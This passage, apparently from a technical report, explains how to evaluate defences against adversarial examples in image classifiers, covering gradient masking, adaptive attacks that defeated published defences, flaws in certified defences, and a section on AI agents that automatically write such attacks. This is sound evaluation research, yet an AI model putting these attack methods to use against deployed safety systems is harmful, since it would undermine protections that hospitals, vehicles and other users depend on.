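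Secret randomness is a more serious argument, because a defender can draw new random numbers for each decision that an attacker cannot know in advance. Guo and colleagues, who proposed the input transformations in the table of nine defences, considered this secrecy "particularly crucial". Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing and padding, thought an attack covering many more of the possible random choices would be computationally impossible.

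Random resizing can produce 12,528 different versions of an image, but the attacker only has to average the gradient over a sample of them at each step. Ten runs per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, and Zhang and colleagues saw no consistent benefit beyond 100. Athalye and colleagues knew how the defences drew their random numbers but not which numbers would come up. They still reduced the accuracy of the model defended by random resizing to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

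Randomness can help when an altered image fools only some of the random versions. If the image fools 20% of them, a single attempt usually fails, but an attacker with three attempts succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A camera that classifies the same altered sign in every frame gives the attacker many more attempts. Randomized smoothing avoids this weakness by counting votes over many noisy copies of the image, and the proof of its robustness holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system generates the noise.

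Keeping the method secret might add some protection. Guo and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that one of their own transformations may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full details of it. Relying on secrecy conflicts with Kerckhoffs' principle, and it offers little protection for software that attackers can buy and take apart.

Masking also harms the defender, whose own tests run into the same useless gradients as the attacker's. The radiology reader's team might measure 62% robust accuracy, write that figure into the safety case and base the abstention limits on it, when the true figure is 11% or lower. An undefended model would have failed the first test, and the team would have known that it needed a defence.

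## How to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

A robustness test is a search for adversarial examples. If the search is weak, a poor defence can get a high score. The tester therefore has to use full knowledge of how the defence works and try as hard to break it as a real attacker would.

### A test procedure

The steps run from cheap to expensive, so that simple mistakes come to light early:

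1. Run the model on unaltered test inputs and check that its clean accuracy matches the developer's figure.
2. Attack it with PGD, raising the number of steps and random restarts until accuracy stops falling.
3. Run AutoAttack.
4. Add attacks that do not use the model's gradients, including adversarial examples transferred from other models.
5. Design an attack on the defence's own mechanism.
6. Count an input as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every one of these attacks.

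A mismatch in clean accuracy usually means the tester has set the model up wrongly, for instance by giving it pixel values from 0 to 255 when it expects 0 to 1. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) mentions a subtler mistake, which is to leave a network in training mode. Random parts of the network may then keep switching off, which makes the gradients random for every attack.

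The number of PGD steps needed varies by model. Twenty were too few for the ResNet-18 of Gonçalves and colleagues. A tester can keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy changes by less than, say, half a percentage point, and then do the same with the number of restarts.

The attack software itself needs testing. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result that all of them together achieved. APGD, an improved form of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A tester can catch a faulty implementation by first attacking a public network whose robust accuracy is well established. The tester should also use a separate program to check the size of the attack's changes to the inputs, as Zhang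 and colleagues recommend.

The last step, combining the attacks input by input, can lower the measured accuracy considerably. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly. PGD breaks 240 of these, and a gradient-free attack breaks 130, including 70 that PGD also broke. Accuracy is 61% under PGD and 72% under the gradient-free attack, but together they break 300 images, so empirical robust accuracy is 55%. If the model is randomized, the tester should classify the final altered images again with fresh random numbers, because an attack that makes many tries may keep an image that fooled the model only once.

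### What AutoAttack's four parts do

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to replace tests that each research group tuned for itself. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that they re-tested more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had stated, often by more than ten percentage points.

| Part | How it searches | What it catches |
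|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the ordinary loss, with a step size that adjusts itself | High scores that come from a badly chosen step size |
| APGD-DLR | The same search with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed at one wrong class after another | Models whose large scores make the ordinary gradient vanish |
| FAB | Looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary | Images for which raising the loss is a poor guide to the boundary |
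| Square | Changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help; uses scores but no gradients | Flat, noisy or misleading gradients |

APGD starts with large steps. If the loss stops rising, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far, so the tester doesn't have to tune the step size by hand.

The DLR loss (for "difference of logits ratio", a logit being a class score before the softmax) divides one gap between scores by another. In its untargeted form it is

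DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 2.0 and the other classes 0.5 and −1.0, the loss is −1.5/3.0, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so the trick that reduced the ordinary gradient to zero in the earlier masking example has no effect here. However, the formula needs at least three classes. The radiology reader and the malware detector have only two each, so their testers would have to use the plain gap between the two scores instead.

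AutoAttack can run its component attacks one after another, each only on the images where all earlier attacks failed. An image counts towards the final robust accuracy only if every attack fails on it. Later attacks have sometimes outperformed AutoAttack, and Talluri cites one that did so on 16 of 20 defences.

### Signs that a test has overestimated robustness

Some results are possible only if an attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Athalye and colleagues described five such signs:

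- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one. More steps within the same radius should help the attacker.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. An attacker with full knowledge can always ignore it and do what the black-box attacker did.
- An attack with no limit on the radius leaves some images correctly classified. Without a limit, the attacker could replace each image with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero.
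- Random changes fool the model where a gradient-based attack found nothing.
- Success does not increase with the radius, although a larger radius includes every change that a smaller one allows.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a defence that these signs would have exposed. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every image the same flat grey. A classifier must then give every image the same label, which is right for only 10% of a test set with ten equally sized classes.

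Passing these checks proves nothing, because masked gradients often produce the signs but need not do so. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, demonstrated this with Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. According to the paper that introduced the defence, it shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked it with changes of up to 4/255:

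| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, gradient averaged over 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| With noise in the weights | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Averaging the gradients showed that the noisy network was 6.4 points less robust than the one without noise, although ordinary PGD had made it seem about ten points more robust. Its clean accuracy was 3.9 points higher, so adding noise seems to have traded some robustness for accuracy. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but warn that even this may miss some cases.

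### How to design an attack on the defence's mechanism

By 2020, almost every new defence paper included some kind of adaptive attack. To test whether these attacks were strong enough, Tramèr, Carlini and their co-workers attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen using only known techniques, and the designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked.

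Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas and left out near-duplicates, so their sample can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail. They did not choose them based on the results, however, and they do not claim that the ideas behind these defences are worthless.

The attacker starts by reading the defence's paper and source code, which often suggest why the original attack failed. The attacker then writes a loss that ought to rise whenever the attack gets closer to success, chooses a way to maximise it, and revises both after each attempt. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Five of the thirteen attacks show how much they differ from one another. All figures are for CIFAR-10, at or near the usual radius of 8/255.

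| What the defence does | What the attack does | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sets all but the k largest values in each layer to zero, which makes the output jump | Estimates a smooth slope from 20,000 small changes to the input | 0.16%, down from 50.0% |
| Rejects images whose class scores change too much when noise is added | Imitates the scores of a clean image from another class and averages over the noise | 0% |
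| Combines four loss terms for each class and rejects unusual scores | Attacks the one term that matters and imitates clean scores | 1% |
| Picks the class whose target point is nearest to the network's output | Attacks that distance directly instead of the ordinary loss | Under 0.5% |
| Takes a majority vote of many two-class models | Removes steps that make the gradient brittle and aims at each wrong class in turn | 5% |

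In the first row, the defence started from an adversarially trained network, so the added layer removed robustness the network already had.

The attack's loss has to match what counts as success against the particular defence, as a 2026 case shows. Dummy-class defences give a ten-class model twenty outputs by pairing each real class with a dummy class, and the model reports either output of a pair as the real class. During training, the model learns to put adversarial images into the dummy partner of their true class.

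Suppose an image of a cat scores 5 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog", and the model reports a cat if either of the first two scores is the highest. A standard attack is designed only to push "cat" below some other score. If it lowers "cat" to 1 and raises "dummy cat" to 6, it has done that, but the model still reports a cat. A successful attack has to bring both cat scores below the score for "dog". *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that lowers both and gives more weight to whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10, the measured accuracy of a leading defence of this type was 29.52% under this attack, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack.

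### How a simple random ensemble defeated AutoAttack

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa found a much larger failure. They placed a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, using adversarial training at a very low learning rate for at most one pass through the data. The denoiser has no component designed to block gradients, yet the combined network kept nearly all its accuracy under 50-step PGD with five restarts. A variant of BPDA that bypassed the gradient masking succeeded almost every time.

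Square and other gradient-free attacks could still find some of the adversarial examples. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such networks into a system that picks one at random for each query. Square decides whether to keep a change by comparing the model's scores before and after it. If a different network handles the second query, the scores may differ for that reason alone, so the comparison no longer reliably shows whether the change helped the attack.

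The CIFAR-10 ensemble with adversarially trained classifiers after its denoisers had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under the adaptive attack. Similar ensembles with ordinary classifiers also scored close to the best published AutoAttack results, but had almost no accuracy under the adaptive attack.

AutoAttack has a version for randomized models, which averages gradients over many runs. But this version contains only gradient-based attacks, so it leaves out Square, the attack most likely to get past masked gradients. If a tester runs the standard version on a randomized model, AutoAttack prints a warning that is easy to miss. The public leaderboard RobustBench avoids the problem by refusing randomized models. A company that tests its own model has no such filter, so it should treat an AutoAttack score for any randomized defence as provisional.

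### Can AI agents do the adaptive testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Within a year, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presented a program that automates part of the work. It searches combinations of known building blocks, such as loss functions and ways to get around a defence's random components. On 10 of 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, it roughly matched AutoAttack or did slightly better. But a search of this kind cannot find an attack that needs a building block it was not given.

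A language-model agent can read a defence's code and write new attack code for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well agents do this. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences, taken from researchers' own code, and 24 tidier versions written as teaching exercises. It counts a defence as broken if the agent reduces the model's accuracy to below half of its clean accuracy.

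The agent works in four steps. It gets the model to run, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM and then extends that to a multi-step attack. The best single agent in the first version of the study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the number of published defences that it got through each step shows where it failed:

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
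| One-step attack | 13 |
| Multi-step attack | 11 |

The agents failed most often before any attack began, when they could not turn untidy research code into a usable function. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. The agents also failed to recognise misleading gradients and work around them, which is the main skill in adaptive testing. They were cheap, however, at about $0.50 to $4 per defence.

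The conference version of the study (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest published success rates for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the exercises. Several agents together broke 37% and 87%, respectively. These agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well do better. But even a perfect agent might not reach 100%, because some defences work. For example, the original adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would count as unbroken.

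Work on language models offers evidence both for and against relying on automated attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised attack algorithms stronger than more than 30 existing ones, and *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants raised attack success against published defences by up to 50–60%. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that human experts routinely outperformed the automated attacks of the time.

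The 2020 claim is therefore too strong, since agents now break some published defences without help. But they left 63% of the published defences in AutoAdvExBench unbroken, and at least some of those probably have weaknesses that an expert would find. A successful attack by an agent, confirmed by an independent check, is enough to show that a defence is broken. If the agent fails, the team still needs a human expert, preferably someone who did not build the defence.

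### Automated diagnostics

Other tools are meant to detect misleading results without requiring a new attack. AUTO-ART, a software framework from April 2026, screens a model before the computationally intensive attacks begin. One of its metrics, the robustness diagnostic index, measures how well the model separates classes in its internal features. Computing it takes about a thirtieth as long as running an attack.

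Another measure, the first-order stationarity condition, checks whether an attack has finished its search. For a change δ within an ℓ∞ radius ε, it is

ε · Σ |gᵢ| − Σ δᵢ · gᵢ

where g is the gradient at the altered image. The value is zero when every input has already moved as far as it can in the direction that the gradient favours. A large value means that the attack stopped too early or that the gradient keeps changing direction. But the value is also zero when the gradient itself is zero, as in a model that rounds its pixel values. A low value can therefore mean that the attack never got started.

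Talluri, who built the framework, reports that 92% of the cases it flagged for masking had masked gradients, so a warning deserves attention. But this figure doesn't measure how many masked models pass without a warning, which matters more in a safety case.

The diagnostic index ranked models much as AutoAttack did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.81, which means the two methods would order at most about one pair of models in ten differently. Agreement with AutoAttack is limited evidence that the index is reliable, because AutoAttack itself rated the random ensemble at 90.8%. Talluri says researchers have validated the index only on convolutional networks. Nobody appears to have confirmed these results independently, so for now such tools can help find problems early but cannot replace any step of the procedure.

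### How to test a certified defence

If a certificate is valid, no attack within its radius can succeed. A tester therefore looks for mistakes in how the developer computed the certificate, and for attacks that it does not cover.

The simplest check is to attack certified images inside their certified radii. For a Lipschitz-constrained network, a single confirmed success proves that the certificate is invalid. For randomized smoothing at α = 0.001, about one invalid certificate in 1,000 is within the stated error, but ten in 1,000 would be suspicious. The tester can also run the certification code on a model whose correct radius is known. For a two-class linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a score of 1, the decision boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away, so any certified radius above 0.2 reveals a bug. Even mature software can have such bugs, and Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed errors in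 three established verification tools.

Rounding can also invalidate a certificate, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic. The errors are usually tiny with 32-bit numbers, but cars and other devices often run networks in 16-bit formats to save time. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. The final rounding alone could therefore change a margin of 0.40 between two scores in that range by up to 0.0625, or about 16%. The developer should subtract a bound on the total rounding error from the margin, and the tester should run the checks on the hardware and number format the system will use.

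A test of randomized smoothing needs to check the noise separately. Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 noisy copies of an image over ten processors but starts them all with the same random seed. The system then classifies only 1,000 different copies, ten times each. If all the votes agree, the software reports a radius of 1.60 for σ = 0.5, when the evidence supports only 1.23. A tester can find this mistake by looking for repeated noise. The seed must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows the noise in advance can search for an image that fools those particular copies. Finally, the theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise, but computers store noisy pixel values with limited precision, and the rounded values can carry traces of the original image that such noise would hide.

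#### Large certificates for wrong labels

A certificate for the received input does not show that this input is close to an unaltered one. The Shadow Attack in *Breaking Certified Defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) exploits this. It ignores the norm limit and penalises changes that look unnatural, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels or strong shifts in colour. The resulting change resembles a soft shadow or tint. The attack can move the image far into the region of a wrong class, so the system can give the false label a certificate as large as those of ordinary images.

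Brightening a 224-by-224 colour image by adding 0.1 to every value is a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 39, far outside the certified radii for such images, which are usually 3 or less. A tester should therefore apply shadows, tints, blurring and patches, and record the label and certified radius for each image. The important figure is the share of images with a wrong label and a radius above ε, since the system would accept these without review.

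#### Attacks that force abstention

A valid certificate does not stop an attacker from making the system refuse inputs. Suppose the system refuses every input with a certified radius below ε. In a Lipschitz-constrained network, a change of size ε can reduce the certified radius by at most ε. An image with a radius of at least 2ε before the attack therefore keeps a radius of at least ε, and the system still accepts it. The attacker may be able to make the system refuse images with radii between ε and 2ε.

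The largest LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10 certifies 81.7% of images at 36/255 and 68.6% at 72/255, so 13.1% of images have a correct label and a certified radius between those two values. An attacker with ε = 36/255 might be able to force the system to refuse any of them. At a hospital with 1,000 images a day, the attacker could cause up to 131 extra refusals, more than the 100 images that its radiologists have time to re-read. To find how many refusals an attacker can actually cause, the tester runs PGD to shrink the margin and counts them. The same reasoning applies to randomized smoothing, except that the sampled radii also vary by chance.

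### How many test images are enough

An accuracy figure also depends on which images happen to be in the test set. For a measured accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At an accuracy of 60%, the 95% margin of error is ±9.6 points for 100 images, ±3.0 for 1,000 and ±1.0 for 10,000. Measuring 60% certified accuracy on 1,000 images therefore does not show that a system meets a 60% minimum, because the true figure could be 57%. The system would need to score about 62.5% on 1,000 images for the developer to be 95% confident that the true figure is above 60%.

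Two defences are easier to compare if the tester runs both on the same images. Suppose defence A scores 62% and defence B 60% on separate sets of 1,000 images. The margin of error for the difference is about ±4.3 points, so the two-point gap is weak evidence that A is better. If both face the same 1,000 images, only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference. If A alone gets 60 images right and B alone gets 40, the difference is still two points, but the margin falls to about ±2.0.

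Boytsov and colleagues report that their ensemble has 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a margin of ±2.5 points at 99% confidence. That margin accounts only for the choice of images, not for the strength of the attack, and an adaptive attack lowered the accuracy by more than 70 points.

The test set needs enough examples of each rare class to measure robust accuracy on that class separately. If only 20 of 1,000 test X-rays show a tumour, a robust accuracy of 60% on those 20 has a margin of error of about ±21 points. Reducing the margin to ±3 points would require about 1,000 X-rays with tumours.

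## How the defences compare on one scale

The best-known figures for three of the defences look easy to rank. A Lipschitz-constrained network reaches 81.7%, an adversarially trained one 73.71% and randomized smoothing 71.1%. But each figure comes from a different test:

| | Lipschitz constraints | Adversarial training | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 81.7% | 73.71% | 71.1% |
| Test images | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
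| Allowed change | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
| Evidence | Proof, so a lower bound | Attacks, so an upper bound | Proof with a small chance of error |

The kind of evidence matters as much as the radius because, as Brau and colleagues point out, robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A linear classifier always has an exact certificate, but the certified radius is small if its margins are small. A network can be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it, so a low certified figure is weak evidence that a model is fragile.

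### Converting between norms

For an image with n values, the two norms of a change δ satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

As with the smoothing certificates, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√n, where n is the number of input dimensions. Covering every ℓ∞ change of up to ε therefore takes an ℓ2 radius of at least ε√n.

| Colour image | Values (n) | ℓ2 radius that covers ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 radius that covers ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ guarantee from an ℓ2 radius of 1 |
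|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 0.87 | 1.74 | 4.6/255 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.66/255 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 27.8 | 55.6 | 0.14/255 |

The gap matters in practice because PGD in the ℓ∞ norm tends to change most input values by the maximum allowed, so the ℓ2 length of the whole change is nearly the largest possible under that limit.

The same ℓ2 radius also allows a less visible change on a larger image. Enlarging a 32-by-32 picture to 224 by 224 by copying each pixel 49 times multiplies the ℓ2 norm of any change to it by √49 = 7, although the change looks the same. An ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet is therefore a milder test than 0.5 on CIFAR-10. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each colour value by 0.66/255 on ImageNet and by 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10.

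Mismatched units can cause a similar error. Many programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation, often about 0.25, before passing them to the network. Dividing by 0.25 makes distances four times as long, so a certified radius of 0.5 in those units is only 0.125 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

### One row per defence

In the table below, M marks a measured figure, C a certified one and E an estimate. All clean accuracies are measured. No single test covers every defence, so each row lists the test images and radius for its figures.

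The first row is an ordinary network that *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* used as a baseline. The second gives Bunzel's averages for 20 adversarially trained networks. The smoothing row is for one-step diffusion, which Lei and colleagues tested. The Lipschitz row is for the largest LipNeXt network that Hu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 million weights. The training cost in that row comes from a different network, which Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*. The last row is for "Ensemble everything everywhere".

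| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack or certified | Training cost, ordinary = 1 | Forward passes per prediction / certificate | Guarantee | What an adaptive attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78%, CIFAR-10 | 0%, ℓ∞ 8/255 (M) | 1 | 1 / none | None | Fool it on every test image |
| Adversarial training | 91.79%, CIFAR-10 | 76.36%, ℓ2 0.5 (M) | 8 to 11 with ten-step PGD (E) | 1 / none | None | Find examples that AutoAttack missed, or use another norm or a larger radius |
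| Randomized smoothing | 76.2%, ImageNet | 41.4%, ℓ2 1.0 (C) | About 1 with a ready-made denoiser (E) | 100 to 1,000 / 10,000 | Proof, with at most a 0.1% chance of error per certificate | Exceed the radius, or force abstentions |
| Lipschitz constraints | 92.7%, CIFAR-10 | 55.8%, ℓ2 0.42 (C) | 1.1 to 2.4 (M) | 1 / the same pass | Deterministic proof, apart from rounding | Exceed the radius, or force abstentions |
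| Gradient masking | 88.9%, CIFAR-10 | 10.9%, ℓ∞ 8/255 (M) | Little extra for simple rounding (E) | 1 / none | None | Fool it on most images |

Lipschitz constraints slow training less when batches are larger, because the constrained layers recompute their weights once per update, however many images the update uses. With 30 images per update, Massena and colleagues' network took 2.36 times as long to train as an ordinary one, but with 100 it took only 1.09 times as long.

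Neither adversarial training nor gradient masking offers a proof of robustness, but adversarial training has held up much better against new attacks. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method, and RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%. In one study, the masking defence's accuracy fell from 61.8% under AutoAttack to 10.9%.

### Attacked and certified networks on CIFAR-10

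Adversarially trained and Lipschitz-constrained networks can be compared more closely on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, because there they are about equally accurate on clean images. The 20 adversarially trained networks average 76.36% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5. The LipNeXt network in the table certifies 55.8% of images at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42.

The difference in radius makes LipNeXt look slightly better than it should. Its certified accuracy falls by about 13 points for each extra 36/255 of radius, so at a radius of 0.5 it would probably be about 49%.

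The difference in evidence has the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues report no accuracy under attack, so LipNeXt's robust accuracy at 0.5 could be from about 49% to 92.7%. The robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks is at most 76.36%. The two ranges overlap, so these figures alone don't show which kind of network is more robust.

Chiron and colleagues showed with small Lipschitz networks that certificates can greatly understate a network's robustness. Even so, the best AutoAttack accuracy at 0.5 among their networks in the earlier table was 51.8%, far below 76.36%. Their networks were much smaller than LipNeXt, which may explain part of the gap.

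The networks also differ in ways unrelated to the defence. Bunzel's average includes networks from as early as 2019, while this LipNeXt is the best of its kind on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training probably gives more robustness at this radius, because it has held up well against new attacks. But if a safety case requires a proof, LipNeXt's robustness counts as about 49% and that of the adversarially trained networks as zero.

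### Two kinds of certificate on ImageNet

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images than Lipschitz constraints do. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed network from 2019 had 37% certified accuracy, and Lei and colleagues' deeper one reached 51.2%. LipNeXt, a Lipschitz-constrained network with two billion weights, reached 22.4%. Lei and colleagues tested only 500 images, so their result has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, but this is much smaller than its lead of almost 29 points over LipNeXt.

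Smoothing also keeps more clean accuracy, although the advantage is smaller than the published figures suggest. Larger radii need more noise, and papers on smoothing usually report results at the best noise level for each radius, so the 76.2% and the 41.4% in the table may come from different settings. Cohen and colleagues' figures do come from a single noise setting, and their network had 57% clean accuracy, compared with 41.0% for LipNeXt.

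In return, LipNeXt needs only one forward pass. With σ = 0.5, a smoothing certificate of radius 1 requires proof that the winning class has more than 97.7% of the vote. That takes at least 301 noisy copies at α = 0.001, even if all of them agree. Lei and colleagues' fastest network takes 0.6 ms per copy, so 301 copies take about 0.18 seconds.

The guarantees also differ, because a smoothing certificate has a small chance (α) of being false. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take many more noisy copies. But lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million only raises the minimum number of copies from 301 to 601. For most systems, a one-in-a-million chance of a false certificate would matter less than a 59% error rate on unaltered images.

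Hu and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that smoothing takes so much computation that most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer. The training data also differ, since LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet. Such images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by about three points at a smaller radius, so adding them to LipNeXt's training is unlikely to close the gap.

### Smoothing and Lipschitz constraints on street scenes

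Massena and colleagues compared the two kinds of certificate directly in December 2025. Their task was semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel a class, such as road, car or person. They used 1,024 by 1,024 pixel street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and measured certified pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that provably keep the correct label under any ℓ2 change of up to ε.

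For a Lipschitz network, each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own certified radius. But the attacker has only one budget for the whole image. Changes to the scores of different pixels combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so to flip a set of pixels with radii R₁, R₂ and so on, the attacker needs

R₁² + R₂² + … ≤ ε²

To find the largest number of pixels that could flip, the program sorts the pixels by radius, smallest first, and adds up the squared radii until the next one would push the total above ε². Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.12, and ε is 0.06. Three of the radii are below ε, so an attacker might flip any one of those three pixels. But the first two squares add up to 0.0025, and adding the third gives 0.0050, which is more than the ε² of 0.0036, so at most two pixels can flip.

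For smoothing, Massena and colleagues used SegCertify, a 2021 method. It labels many noisy copies of the image and tests whether one class has a large enough share of the votes at each pixel. With a million pixels, some tests would pass by luck, so SegCertify makes each test much stricter to keep the chance of an error anywhere in the image below 0.1%. It abstains on pixels that fail, and Massena and colleagues counted those pixels as errors.

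| ε | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Forward passes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 81.80% | 1 | About 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.3 | 53.48% | 60 | 59.8 s |
| 0.10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.2 | 83.13% | 80 | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 77.34% | 1 | About 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing, σ = 0.4 | 38.91% | 60 | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing, σ = 0.2 | 84.84% | 120 | 63.3 s |

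Smoothing therefore matched the Lipschitz network only when it took about 600 times as long. Each extra forward pass added about 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, so 80 passes account for perhaps 4 to 9 of the 62 seconds. Much of the rest presumably went into the statistical tests on a million pixels. Faster code for those tests might reduce the ratio to between 40 and 100, but smoothing would still be too slow for the vehicle camera.

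The table also shows that smoothing with enough copies is more accurate than the Lipschitz network, by 7.5 points at ε = 0.17. A certificate for 0.17 also covers 0.10, so if both smoothing rows with σ = 0.2 used the same network, 120 copies should certify about 85% at 0.10 as well. Massena and colleagues tested the Lipschitz network on the full test set but smoothing on only 100 images, because it takes so much computation. They agree that it is hard for Lipschitz networks to match smoothing that uses many copies or a diffusion model.

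Part of smoothing's lead comes from running SegCertify on an ordinary network, which can be more accurate than a Lipschitz-constrained one. When Massena and colleagues trained both kinds purely for accuracy, the ordinary network labelled 94.41% of pixels correctly and the Lipschitz network 92.07%. The gap was wider on mean intersection over union (IoU), where the ordinary network scored 64.55 and the Lipschitz network 51.80. IoU is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by the total area they cover, and mean IoU averages this over the classes.

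To remove this difference, they ran both methods on the same Lipschitz network, using 128-by-128 photographs of cats and dogs. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to beat the Lipschitz bound and took about 2,000 times as long. They also tested 500 of these images against three segmentation attacks. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack grew with ε, partly because the bound allows combinations of score changes that no real input can produce.

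#### What the average hides

Certified pixel accuracy can be high even when the guarantee for a small, important class is very weak. People cover few pixels in a street scene, so they have little effect on the overall figure. On Cityscapes, the IoU for the "person" class was 47.37% without an attack, and the certificate guaranteed only 3.83% at ε = 0.1. An attacker might not be able to push the IoU that low, but the proof doesn't rule it out. Requirements for vehicles should therefore set a separate minimum for the "person" class.

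Massena and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a Lipschitz network to outline polyps, small growths in the bowel, in endoscope images. The network took about 0.05 seconds per image, fast enough to assist during a procedure. But it could guarantee only that an attack would hide no more than 61.2% of the polyp pixels at ε = 0.1, and no more than 87.1% at ε = 0.3.

These radii are also tiny. On a Cityscapes image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.014/255, which is one-seventieth of the smallest step in an 8-bit pixel value. A network that certifies every frame in real time may still offer no useful protection against a sticker or a change in lighting.

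### Is the lost accuracy inherent?

Nearly every defended network in these comparisons loses clean accuracy. A developer has to accept that loss if it is unavoidable, but more data or better training methods could remove it if the current data or methods are the cause.

#### The case for an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the loss of accuracy can be unavoidable even with unlimited training data. Their proof uses an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the true class 95% of the time. The other features are weak, and each is a random number whose average leans very slightly towards the true class.

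In this example, the class is +1 or −1, and each of 10,000 independent weak features has a mean of 0.03 times the class and a standard deviation of 1. The average of these features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class changes the mean of that average to −0.03 times the class, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 can't change that feature's sign.

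The theorem covers every possible classifier for this problem. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's clean error is at most δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

p · δ / (1 − p)

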